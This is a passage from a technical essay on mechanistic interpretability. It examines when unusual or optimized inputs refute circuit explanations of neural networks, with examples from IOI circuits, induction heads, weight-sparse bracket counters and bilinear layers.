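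*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a forum post, reports a starker case, in a two-layer network with weights set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them. The post then trains a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the outputs of several layers at once, on all 16 possible inputs. The transcoder reproduces every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features act as a lookup table that supplies the final answers directly.

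An ablation on natural inputs was enough to show that this explanation was wrong. The transcoder represents the second layer as computing nothing of its own, but cutting the connection between the layers stopped the network from computing the answer. Such an ablation can therefore replace the odd input in the puzzle, provided that the claim concerns an internal part that a tester can disable.

A commenter still wanted to see inputs other than +1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network disagree, because they cared about faithfulness only where it affected predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The authors replied that two networks could give the same correct answer for every pair of numbers they multiply, even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in school. They thought unusual inputs can expose a wrong mechanism, but that agreement on those inputs isn't enough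 to establish the right one.

### Simplified models and unfamiliar brackets

In those examples, the researchers knew the true mechanism because they had built it in. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied networks that had learned their own mechanism. They trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The trained networks seemed to use a readable method, in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth and the second uses that depth to find the most recent open bracket.

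Researchers often simplify a network's internal vectors before interpreting them. Friedman and colleagues simplified the vectors used by the second layer's attention. With four of the original 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose bracket patterns had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. A version with eight dimensions failed at nesting depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

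Another simplification forced the second layer to put all of its attention on a single bracket. The simplified model matched the original on both familiar and new patterns and diverged only on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. That still counts against it as an explanation of the original network, because it predicts success where the network fails. The result also shows that an explanation can hold for one kind of input outside the training distribution but not for another.

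The researchers saw a similar gap in transformers trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. It was largest for tasks such as repeating a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on such names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code.

These test inputs are well-formed brackets and code that people wrote, so even a mild departure from the training data can expose a difference that the original test missed. It is less clear that the simplified models were wrong about the training data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, but lose finer information that the network needs for harder cases. The difference in outputs is compatible with two explanations. The network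 may have used only the coarse information on easy sequences, in which case the simplified account was correct there and incomplete elsewhere. Or it may have used the finer information all along, in which case the account was wrong from the start.

### When many explanations fit

Ruling out one explanation with a failing input is little progress if thousands of others remain. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations for a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR from two noisy binary inputs. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. A circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average that fit their activations, which gives about 45,500 interpretations in total.

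They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for a place in the network where it might run. Under a causal test like the one in the puzzle, two candidate algorithms had 159 perfect matches in total, so the test also failed to single out one explanation here. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the count but did not make the explanation unique.

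Unnatural inputs can rule out some of the mechanisms that fit the natural data. For example, $a+b-2ab$ and $|a-b|$ both compute XOR when each input is 0 or 1. At (0.5, 0.5) the first gives 0.5 and the second gives 0, so testing the network there would rule out at least one of them. But no input can distinguish $|a-b|$ from $\max(a,b)-\min(a,b)$, because they are equal for all numbers.

Circuits extracted from the same network fall between these extremes. In a small network trained on noisy XOR inputs, the two best circuits did not clearly differ when given more noise or magnified inputs such as (0, 10). In a network trained without noise, the best circuits did differ on such inputs, but the one that handled noise better did worse on magnified inputs, so unnatural inputs alone gave no reason to prefer either.

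Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Similarly, if the aim is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. That defence works for a claim about what the network outputs. A claim that one particular part and no other produces the behaviour needs more support, because an equally good rival explanation counts against it even if both predict every output.

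### Induction heads and random tokens

Anyone who wants to disregard unnatural counterexamples has to account for a well-known finding about induction heads that rests partly on unnatural inputs. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that such heads account for most of a language model's ability to learn from its context.

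Olsson and colleagues identified the heads by measuring attention and copying on random tokens repeated in the same order. They chose this input because hardly any natural text looks like it. In ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word because that word would fit well in the next position, or because it followed the current word last time. The word that followed last time usually fits well too, so natural text cannot easily distinguish the two explanations. In random text, no word fits better than another, so only the repetition can guide the head. Testing on random text therefore serves the same purpose as trying (1,0) in the equal-inputs puzzle.

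If success on random tokens can support a claim about a head, failure on random tokens should be able to count against one. It is fair to treat the two results differently when the claim is only that the head can continue a pattern without help from word meanings. One good demonstration is enough to show that ability, whereas one failure on strange input doesn't show that the head lacks it on normal input. But the same demonstration doesn't show what the head does in natural text.

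*Some common confusion about induction heads*, a forum post by an interpretability researcher, warns against that inference. When random tokens remove all the usual patterns of language, a head may fall back on repetition because nothing else is useful. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, two heads that copy names and two that detect repetition do different jobs, yet all four rank in the top tenth on both of Olsson and colleagues' measures. The author had no confident answer when asked whether some heads might continue patterns in natural text but not in random tokens. They did report heads in GPT-2 small that depend heavily on distant context and score low on random tokens, so failures on unnatural input can mislead too.

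Neuroscientists have had similar trouble with artificial stimuli. Friedman and colleagues mention that early research on the retina used bars and grids. When researchers later used natural images, they found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. The simpler stimuli could not have revealed this function.

Connecting a test on random tokens to natural use takes further evidence, some of which comes from *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024). It ranks heads by their prefix-matching score, which is the attention half of the definition, removes the top 1% or 3%, and measures how well the model learns tasks from examples in its prompt. Removing these heads reduced performance much more than removing the same number of random heads. Heads with high scores therefore matter for more than repeating tokens,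 though this does not show that they account for most in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* treats the broader claim as a hypothesis and notes that later studies found other mechanisms alongside induction heads.

The same standard can apply to failures. If a head stops doing its supposed job on an optimized input, that counts against a claim about natural text to the extent that someone can show the relevant parts working on that input as they do on natural text. Anyone who doesn't require this evidence for successes has no good reason to require it for failures.

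### Narrowing a claim after it fails

Researchers who accept that an input has refuted their claim usually restrict the claim rather than abandon it, and some restrictions are better than others. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied the same habit in mathematics, using the rule that a polyhedron's number of vertices minus its number of edges plus its number of faces equals 2. The rule holds for a cube ($8-12+6=2$) but fails for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it ($16-24+12=4$).

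Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, named the possible responses to a counterexample. They apply to the hypothetical claim that the largest number always gets most of the attention, which fails on the input 40, 40, 40, 41.

- *Surrender* gives up the claim.
- *Monster-barring* denies that 40, 40, 40, 41 is a proper list at all.
- *Piecemeal exclusion* keeps the claim for every list except that one, or except lists of that type.
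- *Strategic withdrawal* retreats to a class that seems safe, such as lists of four different numbers.
- *Lemma-incorporation* finds the step in the argument that failed and makes it a condition of the claim.

The argument for the claim assumed that the smaller numbers together weigh less than the largest. Under the example's attention rule, a number $d$ below the largest has $0.4^d$ times its weight, so for a list with one largest number the missing condition is

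$$\sum_i 0.4^{\,d_i}<1,$$

where the sum runs over the other entries. The list 40, 40, 40, 41 breaks this condition, which also says something about lists that nobody has tried. If the head treats longer lists in the same way, the 41 in 39, 39, 40, 40, 41 should get only 47% of the attention, while a list of different numbers should never fail however long it is, because $0.4+0.16+0.064+\cdots$ never exceeds 0.67.

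The other restrictions are cruder. Excluding only 40, 40, 40, 41 leaves 251 lists in the domain on which the claim fails. Restricting the claim to lists whose numbers are all different is not an error and removes all the failures, but it also excludes 1,527,940 lists on which the claim was true.

Unlike a theorem, a mechanism claim about most inputs can survive an exception, but that doesn't justify dismissing a counterexample because it is ugly. Counterexamples often look monstrous, which makes monster-barring tempting. Lakatos quotes the mathematician Charles Hermite, who wrote in 1893 of his horror at "this lamentable plague of functions which have no derivatives", but the mathematicians who took such functions seriously prevailed.

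### Woodward on limited explanations

In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that a generalization outside mathematics can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it would still hold under a relevant class of changes. Invariance comes in degrees, and a generalization can be invariant even if it has exceptions or applies only within a limited range.

This supports both the mechanic's account of a petrol engine, from the beginning of the report, and the attention claim for lists of different numbers. The seawater example does not refute the mechanic's account, which holds under many changes that matter, such as more fuel or a weaker spark. Similarly, if the 41 in the list 7, 12, 30, 41 is changed to 52, the head attends to the 52 and the network's output changes to match.

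The puzzle's explanation also has a narrow range, but its problem is that changing $X_2$ alone never affects the output, so the supposed dependence on $X_2$ doesn't hold under any intervention. Saying that an explanation was only meant for normal conditions is therefore a good defence of the engine explanation but not of the puzzle's, even though both predict correctly on everything that normally happens.

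### Tests for a legitimate restriction

Adding "normally" to a claim without defining it raises a problem philosophers know from *ceteris paribus* laws, which hold when other things are equal. One example, from PhilPapers' *Ceteris paribus laws*, is that a product's price rises with demand if supply stays constant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, a major challenge for any theory of such laws is whether they have testable content. Earman, Roberts and Smith think that such laws, read as statements of fact, have no place in a scientific theory, and that the phrase "ceteris paribus" serves to point towards other, more respectable claims.

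We can ask that a restriction on a mechanism claim meet three conditions. We must be able to state it without mentioning where the explanation fails or succeeds. A critic must be able to apply it to a new input before running the comparison, as with the rule for normal inputs. Some possible result within the restricted domain must still count against the claim.

| Restriction | Stated independently | Checkable on a new input | Excludes something |
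|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of four different numbers | yes, it describes the training data | yes, look for repeats | yes, a failure on 7, 12, 30, 41 |
| Every list except 40, 40, 40, 41 | no | yes | yes, and 251 other lists already refute it |
| Lists that the network handles normally | no | no, unless "normally" has a separate definition | no, any failure can count as abnormal |
| IOI prompts that name the recipient once | yes | yes, count the names | yes, a wrong answer from the circuit on such a prompt |

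A restriction can meet these tests even if a failure prompted it. For example, researchers may notice only after a search that their training lists contained no repeats. But they can't count the old evidence as new support for the revised claim, because they chose the claim's limits after seeing it. They need to settle the wording and then search again inside the new domain.

Sometimes the terms of an explanation limit which inputs it covers. In the hand-built XOR network, true is +1 and false is −1. If we enter $a=3$, $b=-1$ and $c=d=1$, the network outputs 2, which looks like "true" although c XOR d is false. This doesn't refute the claim that the network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), because XOR is not defined for the number 3. A claim about the arithmetic of the network's neurons does cover this input, so it must give the correct output.

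The condition $x_1=x_2$ from the forum puzzle passes all three tests. It doesn't mention the failure, anyone can check it, and a network that output 0 on (1,1) would still refute the restricted claim. That is enough for a claim about outputs, but not for the claim that $X_2$ causes the output. The restricted claim still covers (1,1), and to find out what causes the output there, a tester has to change $X_2$ while leaving $X_1$ alone. If the restriction rules out that comparison, "causes" no longer has the meaning that made this a claim about a mechanism.

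## Does the failure show a wrong description or a different mechanism?

A critic needs to know what happened inside the network on a strange input, as well as whether that input lies in the claim's domain. Searches for strange inputs often maximize the network's errors at its task, but an explanation may correctly predict those errors. Whether the network does the task correctly is therefore a separate question from whether the explanation predicts what the network does.

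| | The explanation predicts the network's output | The explanation predicts something else |
|---|---|---|
| The network does the task correctly | The claim passes a test, though rival explanations may pass it too | The network succeeds by steps that the explanation omits or misstates |
| The network gets the task wrong | The error supports the claim | The error counts against the claim |

Only inputs in the right-hand column count against a mechanism claim. On the list 40, 40, 40, 41, the invented network wrongly outputs 40. The explanation that the head copies the largest number predicts 41, which puts the input in the bottom right. The input moves to the bottom left if the explanation is that each number gets 2.5 times the attention of the number one below it, because that explanation predicts 40.

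Errors that an explanation predicts can be better evidence for it than correct answers. Every mechanism that does a task properly gives the same answers on ordinary inputs, so correct answers there can't show which mechanism the network uses. Different shortcuts fail on different inputs, so an error that only one of them would produce favours that one.

### A bracket counter that takes an average

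Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (all but about one in a thousand in the sparsest models), which leaves each neuron with only a few connections to trace. In one task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat, such as `[3, 5, 8`, or two if it is nested, such as `[[3, 5, 8`.

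Gao and colleagues extracted the circuit for this task by hand and describe three steps:

- *Detection.* Each opening bracket activates a "bracket detector" in an attention head in layer 2.
- *Averaging.* This head pays equal attention to every token so far, so it outputs the detector's average over the whole context. The strength of this average serves as the network's signal for depth.
- *Thresholding.* A head in layer 4 compares the depth signal with a fixed threshold and produces the double bracket only if the signal is above it.

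In a simplified form, with $b_t=1$ if token $t$ is an opening bracket and $b_t=0$ otherwise, the depth signal after $n$ tokens is

$$d=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}b_t ,$$

and the network closes the list with two brackets if $d$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$. This suggests two ways to mislead it. The numbers below are invented, with $\theta=0.07$:

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Predicted ending | Correct ending |
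|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | ]] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with an unmatched bracket | 2 | 25 | 0.08 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 50 | 0.04 | ] | ]] |

Gao and colleagues tried both attacks. A code comment containing unmatched opening brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Very long nested lists made it use only one. This second error occurred in the complete model, so it was not a side effect of extracting the circuit. The errors on long lists also tracked the model's internal depth signal, which weakened as the model averaged over more tokens.

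These results refute the claim "the network counts depth correctly" and support the claim "it estimates depth by averaging". The long lists are better evidence for averaging than the comments are. A network that kept an exact count of opening minus closing brackets, but included brackets inside comments, would also fail on the comments, but it should not fail on the long lists. A comment containing a matched pair of brackets would be another useful test. The pair would leave an exact count unchanged, but it would probably raise the depth signal under the published description, which has no step that subtracts closing brackets.

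Gao and colleagues write that the model "counts" nesting depth, and they limit the claim to their task's distribution. Someone who knew only that word would expect correct answers on long lists and would take the errors as a counterexample to the explanation, even though the three steps predict those errors.

The long-list attack also worked on dense models (ordinary transformers, whose weights are mostly nonzero) of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't peculiar to weight-sparse models. The dense models may not take an average, though, because other mechanisms could also fail to track a bracket as the list grows. To show that the mechanism is the same, someone would have to find a depth signal inside a dense model and check that it weakens in the same way.

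The published circuit is also a simplification. Attention in layer 3 amplifies the depth signal, partly by repeating the same computation. Gao and colleagues removed it and scaled up the signal from layer 2 to compensate. They checked that the signals from the two layers rise and fall together on the training data, but the signals could still diverge on a strange input. A researcher who uses the simplified circuit to predict an attack should therefore also test the attack on the complete model, as Gao and colleagues did with the long lists.

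### Prompts designed from the IOI circuit

In 2022, Wang and colleagues had used a circuit to design inputs. Their proposed algorithm for the IOI task has three steps: find all the names, remove every name that occurs twice, and output the name that remains. If a prompt mentions both people twice, no name remains, so they tried the prompts with a second "Mary". GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of them.

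The extra sentence might have caused errors whatever name it contained, so Wang and colleagues also ran a control in which the sentence repeated the giver's name. On those prompts the network ranked the wrong name higher only 0.4% of the time, slightly less often than on ordinary prompts. The errors therefore came from repeating the recipient's name, as the algorithm suggests. They point out that someone could have found such simple prompts without knowing the circuit.

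These prompts only partly fit the left-hand column, though, because the algorithm explains why the network has difficulty with them but not why it still ranks the right name higher on 77% of them.

### Three ways to mispredict

When an input does belong in the right-hand column, the output alone can't show what went wrong with the explanation. Suppose that a larger network also outputs 40 on the list 40, 40, 40, 41, where the explanation predicts 41. At least three different things could have happened:

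- *Misdescription.* The named head produces the 40 by its usual rule, which the researchers described incorrectly.
- *Takeover.* The named head favours 41 as described, but another head, idle on lists of different numbers, responds to repeats and outweighs it.
- *Accumulation.* The named head favours 41 and no other single part matters, but thousands of tiny contributions from the rest of the network add up in favour of 40.

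The invented network with one head is a case of misdescription, since the head follows the same attention rule on every list.

### Misdescription: the same heads with a different rule

The failure on prompts with doubled names came largely from a wrong description of the mechanism. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied similar prompts, in which John and Mary go to a shop, a short sentence mentions Mary again, and John gives someone a drink. Some prompts mentioned Mary a third time. For each type of prompt, they compared GPT-2 small with the published IOI circuit, and later with a version of the circuit that had some connections restored. The table gives the average logit difference, which is higher when the output favours the recipient more strongly.

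| Mentions of the recipient | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit with restored connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | not applicable |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

A logit difference of 2.12 corresponds to a probability of about 89% for the right name, counting only the two names. The algorithm gives no answer on these prompts, yet the network usually does well, and the published circuit, which is supposed to carry out the algorithm, does even better.

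The circuit succeeded because of how researchers test circuits. In an ordinary IOI prompt, "John" is the only repeated name, so the circuit keeps the connections from the second "John" to the heads that detect duplicates. The test disables these connections from all other words, including the second "Mary". The duplicate detectors can then respond only to "John", so later heads suppress "John" and the circuit answers "Mary". Nainani and colleagues call this S2 Hacking, after the label S2 for the giver's second mention. The complete network works differently. One of the heads that suppress names divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", whereas in the isolated circuit it attends much more to "John".

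To find out how the network solves these prompts, Nainani and colleagues restored the missing connections from one word at a time. Restoring the connections from the second "Mary" had the effect they were looking for. Restoring those from the first made little difference, and restoring those from other words worsened the match with the network. They then repeated the original search for important heads and found the same 26. The new circuits differed from the original only by 10 extra connections for each additional mention of the recipient.

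The numbers support this account better for three mentions than for two. With three mentions, the restored connections reduced the gap between circuit and network from 1.95 to 0.25. With two, they turned an overshoot of 0.60 into an undershoot of 0.50, an only slightly smaller error. The published circuit also undershoots by 0.36 on ordinary prompts, so part of the remaining gap may be unrelated to the second "Mary". The attention patterns are stronger evidence for the two-mention prompts.

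In the corrected description, the heads weigh the repeated names against each other instead of removing all of them. Two of the suppressing heads attend mainly to the second "John", which helps explain why the network usually answers correctly. An earlier head favours the name that comes first in the prompt, and the network does better when that name is the recipient's. Nainani and colleagues leave the details of this competition to future work.

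When there is only one duplicate, removing every duplicate and weighing the duplicates give the same answer. This resembles the equal-inputs puzzle, in which two explanations agreed on all the data, but here someone has traced the failure and found that the model uses the same heads in both kinds of prompt. The failure on doubled names is therefore evidence against the published algorithm as a description of ordinary prompts too, even though it predicts the right answers there. The claim that these heads do the task still stands.

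Whether this counts as misdescription depends on whether the parts in the claim are heads or connections. On doubled names, the network uses the same heads, but it also uses 10 connections that were missing from the published circuit because ordinary prompts contain no second "Mary" for them to start from. Researchers should therefore state which kind of part a mechanism claim lists.

### Takeover: parts that are idle on natural data

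When Wang and colleagues disabled the three main heads that copy the recipient's name in GPT-2 small, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, although they had expected the network to fail. Other heads had compensated, including eight that became known as backup name movers. Wang and colleagues guess that the cause is dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

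Disabling heads triggered that takeover. Proven cases of an unusual input triggering one are harder to find. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a takeover causes the docstring circuit's "file" answers and that another causes the IOI circuit's failures on romantic objects, but both remain hypotheses.

"Idle" is also a matter of degree. Before Wang and colleagues disabled anything, four of the eight backup heads already behaved much like the main heads, but with less effect on the output. A claim that a part is idle therefore needs a limit, for instance that the part's contribution stays below the tolerance on every natural input tested.

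If a part outside the proposed mechanism really plays no role on natural data, the claim about natural data still holds even if that part takes over on an unnatural input. The counterexample does refute a claim about every input, as well as the claim that only the named parts can produce the behaviour. The researcher can then restrict the claim, preferably by describing the inputs on which the other part takes over, such as lists with repeated numbers. Restricting it to "inputs on which the other part plays no role" would be nearly as circular as defining a task as whatever engages the same circuit.

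If a circuit leaves out parts of the network that were active all along, its failure can look as if a different mechanism took over. The forum post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) gives an example from a replication of Gao and colleagues' method on other tasks. The prompts had the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the network had to continue with "him" or "her", whichever matched the first name. In the data used to extract the circuits, the two names always had opposite genders, so the network could get the right answer either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's.

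The author ran the automatic pruning from 100 different random starting points, and 77 runs produced circuits that did the task well enough. On prompts whose two names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, as the second rule predicts, while the full network gave it 81% on average. Parts outside those circuits must therefore have produced the correct answers, but they may have been contributing on the original prompts too. The author concludes that the network had been following the first rule and that the pruning had missed it. If so, the circuits also misdescribe how the network handles the original prompts.

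To establish that a different mechanism takes over on the counterexample, a researcher has to show that the part of the network outside the described mechanism does nothing on natural data. It isn't enough to disable that part on natural data and see no change in the output, because another part may compensate. A better test also measures what the part adds to the output while the rest of the network is intact.

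### Accumulation: many tiny contributions

A circuit usually leaves out thousands of small contributions on the assumption that they cancel. Suppose that there are 10,000 of them, each either +0.001 or −0.001, and that a total of 1 in either direction would change the network's answer. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a large total. For $n$ contributions of size $a$,

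$$\Pr\big(|S|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{t^2}{2na^2}\right),$$

where $S$ is the total. With $n=10{,}000$, $a=0.001$ and $t=1$, the exponent is −50 and the bound is $2e^{-50}$, which is less than 4 in $10^{22}$.

When an optimizer picks the input, the signs are no longer random. If they all point the same way, the total is 10, but 5,500 positive and 4,500 negative contributions already add up to 1. A shift from 50% to 55% positive is therefore enough to change the answer, although no single part contributes more than a thousandth of what is needed.

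The bound also depends heavily on independence. If every pair of contributions has a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total is

$$a\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)} .$$

With a correlation of 0.01, this is about 1.0 instead of 0.1, so totals large enough to change the answer would be common on natural data. Checking a few pairs of parts would not reveal such a weak correlation, so it is safer to measure the total directly on many natural inputs.

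There is some evidence that small contributions do add up in practice. The forum post on sparse circuits suggests that many parts may each push the output slightly towards the right answer. A pruned circuit could keep only a few of them and still do well because layer normalization rescales the network's internal signal to a standard size, magnifying what is left if pruning shrinks it. When the author held the scale at its value in the full network, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same accuracy. This fits the idea that pruning had hidden many small contributions that all work in the same direction on ordinary prompts.

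Weight-sparse training should reduce the problem. Dense networks contain interference weights, which are small connections between unrelated features that have to share neurons. In another forum post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao argues that setting most weights to zero is a straightforward way to eliminate them, though it makes training take much more compute. But small contributions can also be useful, and the replication's results suggest that sparse networks still have many useful ones.

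If the small contributions cancel on natural data and align only on an optimized input, the description of the main parts was correct, and so was the claim that the rest makes little difference on natural data. That claim would be false if it covered every input. Adding a single missing part to the explanation wouldn't fix it, because the error comes from the small contributions adding up. The researcher could instead state the largest total the omitted contributions can reach, which is 10 in this example.

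### How to tell the cases apart

A researcher who has found a failing input can work through four steps.

1. Run the explanation on the input and compare it with the network at each internal step as well as at the output. If it predicts what the network does, the input supports the claim even if the network gets the task wrong. If it doesn't, the first step at which the two differ shows where to look. A named part may also have changed its job. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* notes that components can have different functions on different subsets of the inputs.

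2. Run the circuit with everything outside it disabled. If it produces the network's unexpected output, the named parts are responsible and the description is wrong. If it produces the output that the explanation predicted, something outside the circuit is responsible. If it does neither, as with the doubled names, the ablation itself may have changed the result. Restoring outside parts a few at a time can then show which of them the circuit was missing.

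3. Count how many outside parts carry the failure. One useful measure is the smallest number that, when restored, brings the circuit's output within tolerance of the network's. For a takeover the number is small. In the example of accumulation with all signs aligned, a tolerance of 0.5 would require restoring 9,500 of the 10,000 contributions.

4. Look for natural inputs that use the same route. The researcher can search a large dataset for inputs that activate the responsible parts in a similar way, and then repeat the first three steps on those inputs.

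The search in the third step can find a convincing set of parts by chance. The forum post's author showed this by changing the task so that the "correct" next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The network had never learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit that followed it more than 95% of the time. That circuit had about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task. A commenter explained that, in a large network, you can get almost any result by disabling parts whose effects cancel in the right way.

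One precaution is to require a single set of restored parts to explain a batch of similar failures, and then to test that set on new failures. The commenter describes the same restriction in adversarial parameter decomposition. There, an adversary that could choose separate ablations for every input might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise.

The fourth step can change how much a strange input counts as evidence. For example, an unmatched bracket in a code comment can occur naturally, because programmers often write [0, 1) for the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. If such a comment makes the network close the next list incorrectly, and the same depth signal is responsible, then the failure also occurs on natural data. It is then a counterexample to the claim that the network closes lists correctly in ordinary Python code, even if the first example was contrived.

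The same search can test accumulation's assumption that the 10,000 signs are independent. If they were, a search of a trillion natural inputs would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a total that reached 1. If the signs had a correlation of 0.01 and the totals were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of natural inputs would reach 1.

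## Must a claim read from the weights hold on every input?

Most of the claims so far came from running a network on data, and the choice of data suggested where they should apply. Researchers can also read a claim from the weights without running the network. It seems that such a claim should hold on every input the network can accept, because the weights and architecture determine the output on all of them. On this argument, a single failure makes the claim false, and researchers can't defend it by saying it was only about natural data, because they used no natural data to derive it.

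The invented network shows why this is attractive. Anyone who watches its head on the training lists will conclude that the largest number always gets most of the attention, but that is false for the list 40, 40, 40, 41. The 2.5-times rule, read from the weights, holds on all 16,777,216 lists, including those with repeats.

### Patterns in the data that the network ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025), in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, give another reason to look at the weights. They criticize methods that split one layer's activations into features without considering how the rest of the network uses them. A common example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of features while using only a few at a time. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that such methods are likely to find features of the activations, which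 summarize statistical patterns, instead of features of the model, which its computations use.

Their simplest example resembles the equal-inputs puzzle. A network takes two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and treats them as unrelated, but every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve. The curve also appears in the activations, because they are transformed inputs. Suppose, for instance, that $y$ always equals $x^2$ and the network computes $x+y$. Someone might conclude that the network finds each input's place on the curve and returns $x+x^2$, which matches its output on all the data. At (2, 0), this account predicts 6, but the network returns 2. The weights on the two inputs are 1 and 1, so reading them would have been enough to reject the account without trying (2, 0).

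In another example, a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. Sparse autoencoder training will favour four features such as "red square", because only one is active at a time instead of two. A red triangle would match none of the four, although the network might still read its colour correctly.

Chughtai and Bushnaq also report that the features they find depend heavily on the autoencoder's training dataset. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) raises a similar doubt. If feature labels score as well on a random network as on a trained one, a good score can't show that the features reflect something the network learned.

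One reader objected that researchers can alter a feature inside the network and see whether the output changes. The reply was that this test gives some evidence that the feature matters but can't easily distinguish the model's own feature from a direction close to it. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that their argument isn't conclusive. They suggest using information from several layers, or decomposing the weights directly "because they are the model".

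Another reader pointed out that someone can know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Researchers usually have to look at data to say that a part of a network responds to biology or to punctuation, even if they found the part by studying the weights.

### Three kinds of weight-derived claim

Whether an unusual input can refute a weight-derived claim therefore depends on what the claim says and how much of it came from data.

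| Kind of claim | Example from the invented network | Effect of the list 40, 40, 40, 41 |
|---|---|---|
| An algebraic fact about a matrix | Each number's attention score is 0.92 higher than the score of the number one below it | None, because the scores are the same whatever the list |
| A claim about what the whole network computes | The network outputs the largest number in any list | Refutes the claim |
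| A claim whose parts or labels came from data | The head is a "maximum finder", a label based on the training lists | Counts against the label only if someone applies it beyond such lists |

(Attention grows exponentially with the score, and 0.92 is the natural logarithm of 2.5.)

No input can refute an algebraic fact about the weights, but that fact may not matter. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) examines whether different attention heads read similar information. It compares the heads' matrices, giving more weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot, because two matrices can agree in directions that the activations hardly ever use. This weighting makes the comparison more informative, but it also makes the result depend on the data that supplied the activations.

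A claim about the whole network covers every input unless its author says otherwise. The author may restrict it if the restriction passes the earlier tests, such as being checkable on a new input. Training on natural data may be a good reason to expect failures on other inputs, but the author still has to state the limit.

A claim whose labels come from data is limited by that data. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), an automated method proposes a short explanation of when each weight should be active and then checks it on held-out data. The paper states that the aim is to understand what a weight does on the full training distribution, so a string of random tokens on which the explanation fails would lie outside the claim's domain, even though the explanation is about a single weight.

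### Bilinear networks

In most networks, it is hard to get from algebraic facts to claims about the output because nonlinear steps lie in between. A perceptron layer usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so nobody can work out its behaviour by multiplying its matrices together. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied a type of layer without this obstacle. A bilinear layer applies two matrices to its input and multiplies the results neuron by neuron:

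$$g(x)=(Wx)\odot(Vx).$$

Any chosen output of such a layer, for example the score for the digit 5, is a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. We can collect the weights of these products in a symmetric matrix $Q$ and rewrite it using its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$x^{T}Qx=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i^{T}x)^2 .$$

Each term squares the input's match with one pattern $v_i$ and multiplies the result by $\lambda_i$. The formula is exact and needs no data. In a network with only one bilinear layer between linear ones, it gives the score of each possible answer for every input, so an algebraic fact is also a claim about the whole network.

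Pearce and colleagues trained small networks of this type on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The top patterns for a digit looked like parts of it, such as the horizontal top stroke of a 5. Most of the 512 eigenvalues were close to zero, and keeping only a handful of patterns per digit reduced accuracy by about 0.01%.

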